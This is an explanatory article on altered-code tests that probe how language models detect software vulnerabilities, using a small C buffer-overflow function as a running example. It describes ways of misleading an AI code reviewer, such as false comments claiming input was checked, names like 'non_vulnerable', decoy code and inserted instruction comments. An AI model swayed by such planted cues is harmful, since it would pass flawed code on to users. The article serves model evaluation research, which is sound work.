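# Testing language models with altered source code: obfuscation, decoys and misleading comments

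## What an altered-code test is and why it is built

An altered-code test is a way to find out how a language model detects security flaws in software. The tester takes source code with a known vulnerability, a mistake that an attacker can exploit, and makes a copy that looks different but behaves the same when run. The copy may have new variable names, an extra statement that never executes, or a false comment about the code. The tester then gives the model both versions. If, over repeated runs, the model consistently finds the flaw in the original but misses it in the copy, its correct answers depended partly on how the code looked.

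Each deliberate change of this sort is called a perturbation. The unchanged code is the original, and a copy with one or more perturbations is a variant. A perturbation should not change the correct answer, so any difference between the model's answers to the original and the variant needs explaining.

### What the model has to answer

In its simplest form, the task is to decide whether one function, a named block of code that does one job, contains a vulnerability. *Top Score on the Wrong Exam* (Risse, Liu and Böhme, 2024) surveyed 81 papers on machine learning for vulnerability detection from leading venues between 2020 and 2024, and found that 88% defined the task this way.

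Here is a function in the C language that could appear in such a test. It serves as the running example from here on.

```c
void save_name(const char *name) {
    char buf[16];
    strcpy(buf, name);
    printf("Saved: %s\n", buf);
}
```

The function copies text from its caller into `buf`, which has room for 16 bytes. C marks the end of a text with a zero byte, so at most 15 characters fit. The standard routine `strcpy` copies everything up to and including that zero byte without checking whether the destination has room. A 20-character name such as `abcdefghijklmnopqrst` needs 21 bytes, so the last five are written to memory beyond the buffer. The C language doesn't define what the program does after that. It may crash, or an attacker may be able to take control of it. The 20-character name is a witness input, which is a concrete input that triggers the vulnerability.

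If every caller checked the length first, nobody could trigger the flaw in the running example. Risse and colleagues examined 151 functions from three popular datasets that they had confirmed to be vulnerable, and in every case they needed information from outside the function to decide whether it was vulnerable. For 82 of 90 functions labelled secure, they could also construct a setting in which the function would be vulnerable. The sample in the running example therefore needs to include the caller, which passes on whatever the user typed, at any length.

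A full answer for `save_name` has four parts: the code is vulnerable, the type is CWE-120, the function is `save_name`, and the line is the third. CWE-120 is "Buffer Copy without Checking Size of Input" in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), the standard public list of vulnerability types. These four parts are the ground truth, the answer that the benchmark counts as correct.

*RustMizan* (2026), a benchmark of 42 real memory-safety flaws in the Rust language, scores all four parts, and the results differ widely between them. In the results published in July 2026, GPT 5.4, Qwen 3.6 Plus, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro worked as agents that could open files, compile code and run commands before answering. They were right about whether a sample was vulnerable 56 to 65% of the time. On naming the vulnerable lines, they scored between 17 and 23 out of 100 on F1, a measure that falls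 both when a model misses lines and when it reports wrong ones. Even the detection figure may overstate their ability. The benchmark computes some of its localization scores over 95 of the 173 samples, and if those are the vulnerable ones, a program that always answered "vulnerable" would be right 55% of the time.

### What a single score hides

Suppose a model correctly identifies the vulnerable line in `save_name`. It may have traced the caller's text into a buffer too small to hold it, but it would get the same score if it had seen the function during training or reacted to the word `strcpy`.

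Contamination, the presence of benchmark items or their answers in a model's training data, is hard to rule out because so much of that data is public code. *OpenAnt* (2026) warns that high accuracy may therefore reflect memorization. The *RustMizan* tests produced direct evidence of memorization when Gemini 3.1 Pro recalled a vulnerability's public identifier and specific line numbers, though nothing in the prompt mentioned a security advisory.

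A model can also do well on samples it has never seen by relying on names and familiar patterns. *On the Generalizability of Neural Program Models* (Rabin, Bui and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from code2vec, a small neural network that predicts names for Java methods. The network correctly named a comparison method `compareTo`, but renaming one variable in the method from `other` to `var0` changed the prediction to `getCount`.

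Vulnerability datasets contain many hints that a model can exploit. Risse and colleagues trained a simple classifier on word counts alone, ignoring the order and structure of the code. On BigVul, one of the two most popular datasets in their survey, it reached an F1 of 0.86, against 0.96 for the best published detector. Training and evaluation took 30 minutes on a laptop. A program can therefore score well on BigVul without any grasp of what code does. The weakness varies between datasets, and on a third one, DiverseVul, the same method reached only 0.11, against 0.48 for the best detector.

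A model could easily use this kind of shortcut on the running example, because a call to `strcpy` is among the most recognizable signs of a vulnerability. *VULPO* (2025) reports that all the models it evaluated were relatively strong on CWE-120 and links such vulnerability types to "highly recognizable code patterns".

One remedy is to pair the vulnerable code with its patched twin, the same code with the flaw fixed:

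```c
void save_name(const char *name) {
    char buf[16];
    if (strlen(name) >= sizeof(buf))
        return;
    strcpy(buf, name);
    printf("Saved: %s\n", buf);
}
```

The call to `strcpy` is still there, but a name of 16 characters or more never reaches it. A model that reacts to `strcpy` alone will flag both versions. In *Uncovering the Limits of Machine Learning for Automatic Vulnerability Detection*, Risse and Böhme (2023) ran this kind of test on six leading detectors of the time, all token-based language models. They used 26,200 C functions, half vulnerable and half patched. Detectors trained on a standard dataset did slightly worse on average than random guessing.

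Equal scores on original code can also hide differences between newer, much larger models. *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (2026) compared models on CruxEval, which tests whether a model can work out what a short program does when it runs. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro performed equally well on the original programs, with GPT-5.2 at 99%. After renaming or rewriting that kept the programs' meaning, GPT-5.2 fell to about 76%, while Gemini 3 Pro held up better. Someone choosing between the two models on their original scores would not have known about this drop. CruxEval does not test security, so the drop does not carry over to vulnerability detection.

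### Changing the code without changing the answer

For the comparison to be fair, the change has to leave the program's behaviour alone. Write P for a program and T for a change applied to its source code. T is semantics-preserving when

T(P)(x) = P(x) for every input x on which P has a defined behaviour.

The two programs must give the same result for every such input, but their text can differ as much as the builder likes. *A Systematic Study of Code Obfuscation Against LLM-based Vulnerability Detection* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines obfuscation similarly, as rewriting code to make it harder to read without changing what it does.

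Three elementary variants of `save_name` show the idea. The first replaces every name that the programmer chose:

```c
void f1(const char *v1) {
    char v2[16];
    strcpy(v2, v1);
    printf("Saved: %s\n", v2);
}
```

The next alteration adds a branch that never runs because its condition is always false. This is noise code, which means that it does not affect the result and does not look dangerous.

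```c
void save_name(const char *name) {
    char buf[16];
    if (0) {
        puts("unused");
    }
    strcpy(buf, name);
    printf("Saved: %s\n", buf);
}
```

The last adds a misleading comment, which makes a false claim about the code. The compiler discards comments, so the compiled program stays the same.

```c
void save_name(const char *name) {
    char buf[16];
    /* The caller has already checked the length. */
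    strcpy(buf, name);
    printf("Saved: %s\n", buf);
}
```

The comment is another reason to include the caller in the sample. The model can then check the comment's claim and find that it is false, whereas a model given only this function could reasonably accept the comment as information about code it couldn't inspect.

In all three variants the buffer still has 16 bytes, nothing checks the length, and the 20-character witness still writes five bytes too many. Some of the labels move, however, so the builder has to update the ground truth to match.

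| Version | What differs | Vulnerable? | Function | Line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | nothing | yes, CWE-120 | `save_name` | 3 |
| Renamed | all chosen names | yes, CWE-120 | `f1` | 3 |
| Unused branch | three added lines | yes, CWE-120 | `save_name` | 6 |
| False comment | one added line | yes, CWE-120 | `save_name` | 4 |
| Patched twin | a length check | no | none | none |

Published tests also make other kinds of changes. Some insert decoys, which look vulnerable or worth investigating but are harmless. Others add instruction comments, which are instructions to the model about what to do or report. Some combine several changes in one sample.

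The definition of T counts fixing a bug as semantics-preserving, as the patched twin shows. For names of up to 15 characters, the twin does exactly what the original does. For longer names, the original has no defined behaviour, so the definition places no requirement on the twin. Risse and Böhme avoid this problem by setting their condition on the label instead. They imagine an oracle g that returns 1 for code with a vulnerability and 0 for code without one. A change t is acceptable on a dataset if g(t(c)) = g(c) for every sample c, and "label inverting" if g(t(c)) ≠ g(c) for every sample. They expect a good detector to keep its correct answer under acceptable changes and to switch it under inverting ones. A benchmark builder needs both the behaviour condition and the label condition, and has to confirm separately that the vulnerability is still present.

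### Two answers that must agree

Software testers faced a version of this problem long before language models. Ordinary testing requires knowing the right output, and often nobody does. In *Metamorphic Testing*, Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998) proposed a way to test programs without that knowledge. One of their examples is a program that finds the shortest route between two points in a network. In a large network, nobody can easily confirm that the route is the shortest. But if every link runs both ways, the distance from x to y must equal the distance from y to x. A tester who doesn't know the true distance can therefore run the program in both directions, and if the two results differ, at least one of them is wrong.

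An altered-code test checks whether a model gives the same output for programs that mean the same thing, as Rabin and colleagues say neural models of code should. If the model finds a vulnerability in the original program but misses it in the variant, the result is a downgrade, and the reverse is an upgrade.

Altered-code tests are useful even when a benchmark comes with answers. The model may have memorized those answers, in which case getting them right is poor evidence that it can understand the code. The answers are also often wrong. When Risse and colleagues rechecked 100 functions labelled vulnerable from each of three datasets, they found that only 39 to 65 of each 100 were vulnerable. If a model gives different answers for two versions of the same code, that reveals a problem even when the label is wrong.

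*RustMizan* checks that its method can catch memorization by deliberately training three open-source models on the unaltered benchmark. Training raised their line F1 by 47 to 72 points, and altering the code then lowered it by 44 to 77. For the four frontier models, neutral changes such as renaming and loop rewriting moved average line F1 by only half a point. This is evidence against widespread memorization of the benchmark, but it is weaker than the average suggests, because Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell by 3.5 points while Qwen 3.6 Plus rose by 5, and scores that start near 20 have little room to drop.

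A bad detector can also give consistent answers. One that answers "vulnerable" to everything will never contradict itself across variants, and only a test on the patched version of the code will reveal the problem. A consistent, correct verdict can still rest on unsound reasoning. *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (2026) describes a model that based its reasoning on an outdated comment even though it could read the actual implementation.

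### From small classifiers to agents

The first studies tested small neural networks that label code. *Adversarial Examples for Models of Code* (Yefet, Alon and Yahav, 2019) showed that minor edits with no effect on a program's behaviour could change these networks' predictions. In 2020, Rabin and colleagues systematically compared six kinds of change, and the number of publications increased from that year. *Metamorphic Testing of Deep Code Models* (Asgari, de Koning and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 45 studies available by September 2024, which contained 121 different transformations. Renaming appeared in 86.5% of the studies and dead code in 64.5%, but fewer than a tenth altered comments.

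*ReCode* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) is a benchmark for code generation. It includes more than 30 changes that could plausibly occur in everyday programming, such as typos in a description or a different naming style, and scores models on their worst result across several altered prompts.

Later studies tested larger models, and then agents. In 2025, Li and colleagues tested 15 language models and two coding agents, grading whether they identified a vulnerability's type and location as well as its presence. In *Capture the Flags*, Honarvar, Coppock and colleagues (2026) turned each of 16 hacking puzzles into a family of 24 equivalent versions. In these puzzles, the solver exploits a planted flaw to recover a secret. The agents tested, which included Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, coped well with renaming and with single insertions, but did worse when several changes were combined.

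## Renaming, restructuring and obfuscation

The simplest perturbations rewrite code already in the sample. They range from changing one variable name to translating a whole function into an invented machine language. Each removes cues a reader would normally use.

In a December 2025 study, Li and colleagues sorted 19 obfuscation techniques into three classes. Layout techniques change how the code looks, data-flow techniques change how it stores and accesses values, and control-flow techniques change how it arranges its steps.

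### Layout: names, comments and syntax

Renaming is the most familiar layout technique. A good name shows what something is for. Li and colleagues give the example of `isAdmin`, which indicates a check on the user's privileges. Once a meaningless string replaces that name, the model has to infer the variable's purpose from how the code uses it.

The effect of renaming depends on the flaw. In the running example, renaming turns `save_name` into `f1`, but `strcpy`, the strongest hint of a buffer overflow, keeps its name because it belongs to the standard library. A missing privilege check has no such call to reveal it, so renaming probably removes more of the information a model would use to find one.

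The choice of new names also matters. Li and colleagues used meaningless strings of letters and digits. *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* used common names from 50 popular Python projects, which look natural but are unrelated to the program being tested. *SecureMind*, a benchmark of memory flaws by Wang, Jacob and colleagues (2025), included misleading names, some of which suggest a vulnerability while others make a vulnerable function sound harmless. A model that fails on meaningless names may have lacked information that the original names provided, whereas one that fails only on misleading names has probably relied on the names rather than the code.

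Other layout techniques delete comments, scramble the spacing, or replace one construct with an equivalent one, such as a `for` loop with a `while` loop or a recursive function. The code then looks less familiar, and the model has to confirm that a rewritten loop still repeats the same steps the same number of times.

Li and colleagues also count mixing languages as a layout change, although it alters far more than the code's appearance. One version replaces part of the program with assembly language, the readable form of a processor's instructions. Another moves part of it into a second language, for example by having a Python program load a compiled C library. The model then has to follow a value between two languages with different rules. Benchmark builders also risk removing the vulnerable code from the sample if they move it into a compiled library without including the library's source.

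### Data flow: how the code stores its values

Data-flow techniques replace constants with calculations, cut strings into pieces, bundle separate variables into one structure or split a structure apart. They may also reorder fields, move a variable to a wider scope, or fetch a value through a function instead of reading it directly. Here is the running example with one constant and one string encoded:

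```c
void save_name(const char *name) {
    char buf[(40 - 8) / 2];
    strcpy(buf, name);
    printf("Sav" "ed: %s\n", buf);
}
```

The buffer still has 16 bytes, but the number 16 no longer appears in the code. A model that has learned to detect a small fixed buffer next to an unchecked copy has to calculate the size first. In a longer program, it might also have to find which structure field now holds the size.

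### Control flow: how the code arranges its steps

The mildest control-flow technique adds an opaque predicate, a condition that always has the same outcome, though not obviously. For example, n × (n + 1) is even for any whole number n, so a branch that requires an odd result never runs. The model has to infer that the branch never runs before it can ignore it.

Flattening breaks a function into blocks and puts them inside a loop, where a counter decides which block runs next:

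```c
void save_name(const char *name) {
    char buf[16];
    int step = 1;
    while (step != 0) {
        switch (step) {
        case 2: printf("Saved: %s\n", buf); step = 0; break;
        case 1: strcpy(buf, name); step = 2; break;
        }
    }
}
```

The lines no longer appear in the order they run, so the model has to trace the values of `step` to determine that the copy runs before the print.

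Virtualization changes the source the most. It translates the function into a small, custom instruction set and adds an interpreter to run those instructions. The source then consists mostly of the interpreter, which would look much the same for any program, and a list of numbers encoding the instructions. To find the flaw, the model has to work out what each number means and reconstruct the original steps before it can check whether the copy fits the buffer.

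### How Li and colleagues tested the techniques

GPT-4o rewrote each of 565 vulnerable files in twelve ways, some of which combined related techniques. The files come from existing datasets and are in four languages. The Solidity files are smart contracts, short programs that run on a blockchain. The C, C++ and Python files come from real software projects and are several times longer, though none exceeds 500 lines.

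Fifteen models then looked for vulnerabilities in the originals and the rewritten files. They included GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, o3-mini, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and several Qwen and Llama models, all of which predate the strongest models of late 2026. Each report received one of four scores:

1. The model reported no vulnerability.
2. It reported vulnerabilities, but not the right one.
3. It reported only the right one.
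4. It reported the right one along with others.

A downgrade is a fall from a score of 3 or 4, which counted as success, to 1 or 2. The scale does not penalize extra reports, and every file is vulnerable, so a model can score higher by listing many possible flaws. On the original C++ files, Llama 3.1 8B reported at least one vulnerability every time but named the right one in only 24% of cases.

Llama 3.3 70B assigned the scores, and Li and colleagues checked its grading on 100 cases. The model was also one of the 15 tested, so it graded its own reports.

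The table gives the results by dataset. The detection rates are averages over the 15 models, and the fourth column of figures shows downgrades as a share of the flaws the models initially found.

| Dataset | Files | Flaws found in originals | Downgrades, share of all comparisons | Downgrades, share of flaws found | Upgrades, share of all comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smart-bugs (Solidity) | 128 | 58% | 10.7% | 18% | 8.1% |
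| PrimeVul (C) | 143 | 15% | 8.4% | 58% | 7.1% |
| ReposVul (C++) | 84 | 19% | 9.2% | 48% | 6.4% |
| ReposVul (Python) | 210 | 17% | 7.5% | 44% | 6.7% |

Li and colleagues conclude from the overall rates that Solidity is the most sensitive language. Those rates are misleading because they also count flaws that the models had already missed in the original code. Among the flaws the models had found in the original code, detection was most stable for Solidity. On the other three datasets, the models missed roughly half of these flaws once the code was altered.

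Those starting scores are very low. The best model on the original C files, DeepSeek-R1, named the right vulnerability in 29% of them, and no model did better than that on C++ or Python. This may be partly due to missing context, since Risse and colleagues found that deciding whether a function is vulnerable often requires code from elsewhere. A model that finds so few flaws may also be finding some of them by luck, and it would not reliably find those again on a second attempt.

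Some answers would therefore change even if nobody altered the code. Li and colleagues set the models' temperature, which controls randomness, close to zero and assumed this made the answers repeatable. Wang and colleagues checked that assumption in their own benchmark by giving models the same prompt ten times. Even at a temperature of zero, consistency averaged 0.96 on a scale where 1 means complete agreement. In one case, GPT-4o called a patched file vulnerable in one run out of ten. Without repeated runs on the original code, nobody can tell how many of the downgrades and upgrades come from the rewriting.

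### Virtualization and mixed languages

Random variation cannot easily explain the largest effects. Li and colleagues report an "attack success rate" of about 80% for virtualization on C and C++, and about 75% for mixed languages. The results for DeepSeek-R1, each given as the share of files in which the model named the right vulnerability, show how uneven the effects were.

| Version | Solidity | C++ | C |
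|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 78% | 24% | 29% |
| Meaningless names | 75% | 18% | 24% |
| Inline assembly | 74% | 10% | 28% |
| Calls to another language | 80% | 7% | 16% |
| Flattened | 81% | 24% | 30% |
| Virtualized | 74% | 5% | 5% |

Flattening makes code tedious for people to read, but it barely affected DeepSeek-R1. Virtualization eliminated most of the model's successes on C and C++ but hardly affected its results on Solidity. This may be partly because the Solidity contracts are shorter, averaging 35 lines compared with 256 for the C files.

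Li and colleagues also report that models with fewer than 8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, were much less stable than larger ones. There is little evidence for this boundary, because the only models they list below it are two Qwen models with 7 billion parameters each. They found more downgrades in the Qwen and Llama versions trained to reason at length than in the ordinary versions.

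Li and colleagues also ran a much smaller test on two coding agents, GitHub Copilot running GPT-5 and Codex running GPT-5-Codex. From each dataset, they chose the five files with the most marked downgrades in the main experiment and the five with the most marked upgrades. The agents generally found more flaws than the plain models, both before and after rewriting. Inline assembly in Solidity and virtualization in C and C++ still hindered detection. In one set of five contracts, Codex found all five flaws in the original code but only two after the code was rewritten with inline assembly.

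Each group has five files, so one file can change a group's result by 20 percentage points. Li and colleagues ran DeepSeek-V3 inside Copilot and traced its losses on the Python files under four kinds of rewriting to a single file. They also describe the agents' results first as substantially more robust than those of plain models, then as almost identical in their rates of downgrade and upgrade. These descriptions are incompatible, and forty hand-picked files are not enough to determine which is right.

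### Did the rewritten files keep their flaws?

All these results depend on GPT-4o having left the vulnerabilities in place. Li and colleagues say they checked every rewritten file by hand and corrected any errors, but they do not describe compiling the files, testing them or trying to trigger the vulnerabilities.

Twelve versions of 565 files make 6,780 files to check. At their original lengths, they would total about 1.2 million lines, and obfuscation often makes code longer. A renamed function is easy to check by eye, but to check a virtualized one, the reader has to decode the instruction list and confirm that the interpreter reproduces the original error, which is the same task that most of the models failed.

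The instructions to GPT-4o add to the doubt because they required it to preserve the program's functionality and "maintain code correctness", but did not require it to preserve the vulnerability. A fix can leave all defined behaviour unchanged, as the patched twin in the running example shows, so GPT-4o could have removed the flaw while following its instructions.

Two of the study's results are consistent with this worry. Li and colleagues found that detection failed more often when rewriting had made the code simpler. They attribute this to the loss of helpful context, but GPT-4o may also have left out part of the program, including the flaw. DeepSeek-V3 also reported at least one vulnerability in every virtualized C++ file, compared with 70% of the originals. Some of those reports may have been correct, since a hastily written interpreter can easily contain memory errors of its own. They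 would still count as failures because they do not match the original label.

The findings on renaming and deleted comments therefore deserve more confidence than those on virtualization. The true effect of virtualization may be smaller than the reported 80%, though none of this proves that the flaws disappeared.

### Why obfuscation can raise scores

The upgrades are nearly as common as the downgrades, which is odd if obfuscation only makes code harder to understand. Li and colleagues suggest that obfuscation sometimes removes misleading cues. If the function in the running example were called `save_checked_name`, a model might infer that somebody had already checked the length. Renaming the function to `f1` would remove that cue and leave only the unchecked copy as evidence.

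Deleting comments could also improve detection. After GPT-4o removed the comments, DeepSeek-R1's detection rate on C rose from 29% to 35%, and DeepSeek-V3's on Solidity rose from 83% to 88%. Comments can be out of date or too reassuring, and without them the model has only the code to judge.

Another explanation is that unreadable code looks suspicious to the models, so they report more vulnerabilities. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model reported some vulnerability in 39% of the original C files and in 80% of them after renaming. More reports give a model more chances to name the right flaw, and the four-level score does not penalize wrong ones. A tester would have to obfuscate the patched versions of the files as well and count the false alarms to distinguish better understanding from a greater tendency to report flaws. Li and colleagues report results only for vulnerable files.

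### Renaming and stronger models

GPT-5.2's drop on CruxEval after renaming matters because GPT-5.2 is much stronger than the models in Li and colleagues' main experiment. But the details of the study make it less clear that the changed names caused the drop.

The researchers ran every altered program to confirm that its output had not changed, so the original answers were still correct. They also ran one test that kept the programs but supplied new inputs, and another that kept the programs and inputs but reworded the prompt, asking the model to track data types and consider whether the program would raise an error.

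| What changed | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 99.2% | 99.2% |
| Names | 75.8% | 98.4% |
| Syntax, order of statements, unused code | 76.4% | 95.8% |
| Inputs only | 79.6% | 99.4% |
| Prompt wording only | 76.2% | 99.4% |

The last two rows cover 684 of the programs, on which both models originally scored 99.1%. GPT-5.2's score fell by about 20 points or more with every change to the published form of the test, including one that left the code and inputs untouched. This could be because the model saw the benchmark during training or because it is unusually sensitive to wording. Renaming was only one of several changes that had the same effect. Both models ran on default settings, and the prompt asked for the answer with no extra text, so the results provide little evidence of how GPT-5.2 would do with more room to reason.

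Renaming mostly had a small effect on the other models. The average loss across all 14 models was 4.3 points, and GPT-5 Nano, a smaller relative of GPT-5.2, lost about 3. These losses are closer to the *RustMizan* result, in which neutral changes barely affected the performance of four frontier models on a security task.

*HEJ-Robust* (Rabbi and Yang, 2026) found a much larger effect on program repair, where the model has to fix a bug so that the program passes a set of tests. Rabbi and Yang made eight kinds of change to 164 short Java programs with planted bugs, producing 1,450 altered cases, and gave each model ten attempts per bug. Renaming a single local variable cut the share of bugs repaired by 50 to 57%, even though the new names were plausible choices for a programmer. Renaming a method reduced it by at most 8%, and renaming a parameter changed it little in either direction.

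The published success rates appear to contain an arithmetic error. For a group of seven bugs, the paper gives rates of 12.5%, 22.2% and 30%, but repairing a whole number of the seven bugs could not produce any of these. The rates match 1/8, 2/9 and 3/10, which is the number of repaired bugs divided by the sum of that number and the total. If the same error affects the renaming results, the model CodeT5-base repaired 33 of 100 bugs before the change and 14 after it, so the real loss was slightly larger than published.

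The bigger limitation is the choice of models. Rabbi and Yang tested five versions of PLBART and CodeT5, small models that other researchers had trained specifically for repair. They suggest that such models rely heavily on names from their training data. Their results show that renaming can severely harm the performance of such models, but are poor evidence about the general-purpose models of 2026.

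### Newer models and disguised flaws

Yan, Arora and colleagues (2026) directly compared older and newer models in *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning*. They needed a model that could recognize deliberately disguised vulnerabilities, so they tested three candidates on 300 samples covering 15 types of flaw. Half of the samples were designed to escape conventional analysis tools, and the other half to escape GPT-4.

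GPT-4 found 12% of the flaws in the samples aimed at it when asked an open question. On the same samples, GPT-5 mini found 94.7%, and GPT-5.4, which the researchers used in April 2026, found 88.7%. When the prompt named the vulnerability to look for, GPT-4 found 22.7%, while the two newer models found 98% and 100%.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to GPT-4, because these samples targeted its particular weaknesses. On the other half of the samples, which did not, GPT-4 still found only 36%, while the newer models found more than 90%. All 300 samples are vulnerable, so these figures don't measure how often the newer models raise false alarms. Even so, they are a good reason not to assume that a weakness in GPT-4 or GPT-4o persists in its successors.

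*Robustness and Trade-offs for Code LLMs on Protected Code* (Wen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found similar resilience in code translation, a task unrelated to security. Seven models translated short programs from C++, Go, Java and JavaScript into Python, and tests checked whether the translations worked. The researchers obfuscated the programs in five ways, including renaming, adding unused branches, and removing comments and spacing. GPT-4.1 correctly translated 92.9% of the plain programs and 90.0% of the obfuscated ones. Qwen3-Coder-30B improved slightly, from 88.3% to 90.5%, while the weaker Qwen2.5-Coder-14B fell from 71.8% to 59.6%.

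Wen and colleagues then asked each model to restore the code to a readable form before translating it. Six of the seven models did worse than when they worked on the obfuscated code directly. With this extra step, GPT-4.1 correctly translated about 70% of the programs that obfuscation had caused it to get wrong, but failed on about 8% of those it had got right. Because it had got most of them right, it made more errors overall. In one Java program, a weaker model introduced a bug during restoration by changing where a loop stopped.

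These programs are easier than the files in Li and colleagues' study, and none of the five methods uses flattening or virtualization. The problems also come from HumanEval, a well-known public set of 164 exercises. A model that recognizes an exercise can write the Python answer from memory without decoding the given program.

### How much obfuscation a test should use

Heavy obfuscation is useful in a benchmark because a virtualized function looks nothing like the code it came from, so a model is unlikely to recognize it from training. It can also distinguish between strong models that all do well on renamed code. Some people need to analyse such code in their work, including malware analysts and, as Wen and colleagues point out, engineers who audit or maintain protected software with the owner's permission.

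Asking a model to review a function rewritten as a list of invented instructions is a poor imitation of ordinary code review. Programmers rarely submit such code, and a reviewer who received it would probably send it back without looking for a buffer overflow. A model that answered "this code is deliberately unreadable and should not be merged" would be giving useful advice, but it would score 1 on the four-level scale, the same as a model that saw nothing wrong. Renaming, reformatting and equivalent syntax are much closer to the differences between real codebases.

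A failure on heavily obfuscated code is also hard to interpret. When DeepSeek-R1 misses a flaw in a virtualized C file, it may have failed to reconstruct the program, or it may have reconstructed it but overlooked the missing length check. Only the second is a failure of security reasoning. A tester could distinguish the two by also asking what the altered program does on a few harmless inputs, much as CruxEval does. If the model answers correctly but still misses the flaw, reconstructing the program is unlikely to be the main problem. None of these studies asks a model both questions about the same vulnerable samples.

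An agent that can run code may be able to watch what an obfuscated program does instead of working it out from the text, as in Honarvar and colleagues' hacking puzzles, some of which had been obfuscated. The agent's score then depends partly on how well it uses its tools, so comparing it with a model that can only read the source measures more than how well each understands code.

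## Inserted code: irrelevant statements and decoy flaws

Unlike renaming and restructuring, insertion adds code without changing the existing code, so the model has more to read and rule out. The model's task differs considerably depending on whether the new code runs and whether it looks dangerous, though people often call all such additions noise.

### Noise and decoys

The simplest addition is code that never runs, such as the `if (0)` branch in the running example. It tests whether the model can work out which lines the program can reach.

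Dead code is a fairly natural test because real projects contain a lot of it. *DCE-LLM* (2025) reports that many public datasets used to train models include dead code, and that models still struggle to locate it in long inputs.

Inserted code can also run without achieving anything:

```c
void save_name(const char *name) {
    char buf[16];
    int total = 0;
    for (int i = 0; i < 8; i++)
        total += i;
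    strcpy(buf, name);
    printf("Saved: %s\n", buf);
}
```

The loop adds up the numbers from 0 to 7, and nothing uses the total. These lines are reachable, so the model has to trace `total`, determine that it never affects `buf` or `name`, and find the lines that matter. Honarvar and colleagues' hacking puzzles also include inserted loops and functions.

Both additions are noise code, because neither looks dangerous. A decoy does:

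```c
void save_name(const char *name) {
    char buf[16];
    char tag[8];
    if (strlen(name) < sizeof(tag))
        strcpy(tag, name);
    strcpy(buf, name);
    printf("Saved: %s\n", buf);
}
```

The new lines copy the name into a second buffer, `tag`, only if the name has at most 7 characters, which fit with the terminating null byte. The copy on line 5 is therefore safe, but the one on line 6 is as dangerous as before. The decoy tests whether a model can tell a safe use of a risky function from an unsafe one. A model that reacts to the word `strcpy` will flag both lines, and one that treats any length check as protection for the whole function will flag neither.

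Other decoys contain an operation that would do harm if it ran, but they are safe because no input can reach it. These also test whether the model can work out which code is reachable. A mistake matters more here than it does with noise, because a model that wrongly thinks an overflow can run will report a flaw that doesn't exist, whereas the same mistake about a harmless `puts` matters little.

A yes-or-no verdict on a vulnerable sample can't show whether a decoy misled the model. If the model mistakes the decoy on line 5 of the example for the real flaw, its verdict of "vulnerable" still gets full credit. The tester also needs to ask for the flawed line or the reason for the verdict.

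### SecLLMHolmes, an early test

*LLMs Cannot Reliably Identify and Reason About Security Vulnerabilities (Yet?)* (Ullah, Han and colleagues, 2023) introduced SecLLMHolmes, a benchmark that includes both noise and decoys. They tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, two versions of Google's PaLM 2, three sizes of Code Llama, and StarChat, all as they stood in October 2023. Those models are long out of date, so the results are mainly of historical interest, but later researchers have reused the design.

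The benchmark has 228 samples, of which 150 are altered versions of hand-written programs. Ullah and colleagues divided the alterations into two groups. The seven "trivial" ones are randomly renamed functions, randomly renamed parameters, unreachable code, a useless extra function, code inside comments, extra spaces and extra line breaks. They applied each to the same 12 programs, half vulnerable and half patched, which covered out-of-bounds writes in C and SQL injection in Python.

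The six "non-trivial" alterations target particular associations. Three change names, for example by calling an unsafe function `non_vulnerable`. The other three add a risky library function but use it safely, add a protective function that doesn't make the code safe, or give a risky function the name of a safe one.

Irrelevant code had a small effect. For the five best models, with three prompts each, unreachable code turned 11 of 180 verdicts from right to wrong, and a useless function turned 7. The largest effect of unreachable code was to turn 3 of 12 verdicts wrong, for GPT-4 with a step-by-step prompt and for the largest Code Llama model with a prompt that included worked examples. With their other prompts, it turned none of either model's verdicts wrong. Chance could explain differences of this size, because GPT-4 also gave inconsistent answers on unaltered code. When Ullah and colleagues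 gave it one vulnerable sample ten times at a temperature of zero, it found the flaw in four runs with one prompt and eight with another.

The paper's best-known result is that changing names or adding library functions could lead to wrong answers in 26% of cases for PaLM 2 and 17% for GPT-4. Each figure covers both kinds of change. The table uses the detailed counts to break these results down, showing how many verdicts went from right to wrong over all three prompts.

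| Non-trivial alteration | PaLM 2 (two versions) | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Names | 61 of 216 (28%) | 7 of 108 (6%) |
| Library functions | 16 of 180 (9%) | 11 of 90 (12%) |

PaLM 2 was mostly sensitive to names, and naming an unsafe function `non_vulnerable` accounted for 37 of its 61 losses. GPT-4 lost more to library functions. The 17% figure is also closer to GPT-4's worst case than to its average. GPT-4 lost 10 of 66 verdicts with one prompt, but only 5 and 3 with the other two.

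The decoys, which are harmless uses of risky functions, changed GPT-4's explanations far more than its verdicts. It lost 3 of 36 correct verdicts and 14 of 36 correct explanations. In one published example, a C function allows four bytes of output for each input character but writes five for an ampersand, so a string of ampersands overflows the buffer. After the researchers added a safe call to `strcat`, GPT-4 still answered that the code was vulnerable but attributed the flaw to `strcat`. The explanation scores are approximate because they come from an automatic comparison with a reference answer, but scoring error is unlikely to explain a gap this wide.

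### The same alterations on later models

Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, repeated the six non-trivial alterations on GPT-4o, o3, Claude 4, Gemini, Llama 4 and Qwen3, using C and C++ functions from BigVul. They also tested UniXcoder, a much smaller model they had trained on the same dataset. Misleading function names and ineffective protective calls still misled all seven models.

Inserting the safely used risky function shifted the models' answers in different directions. Claude 4, Gemini and Qwen3 answered "vulnerable" more often, as one would expect of models that react to `strcpy`. The other models answered "not vulnerable" more often. Perhaps a visibly careful copy makes the rest of the function look careful too, although the experiment doesn't test that explanation.

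GPT-4o appeared to be the most robust, with an average relative change in accuracy of about 4%, compared with about 19% for Gemini and Llama 4. Wu and colleagues warn that this is largely because GPT-4o's accuracy on one set of samples was already low before the alteration, so it could not fall much further.

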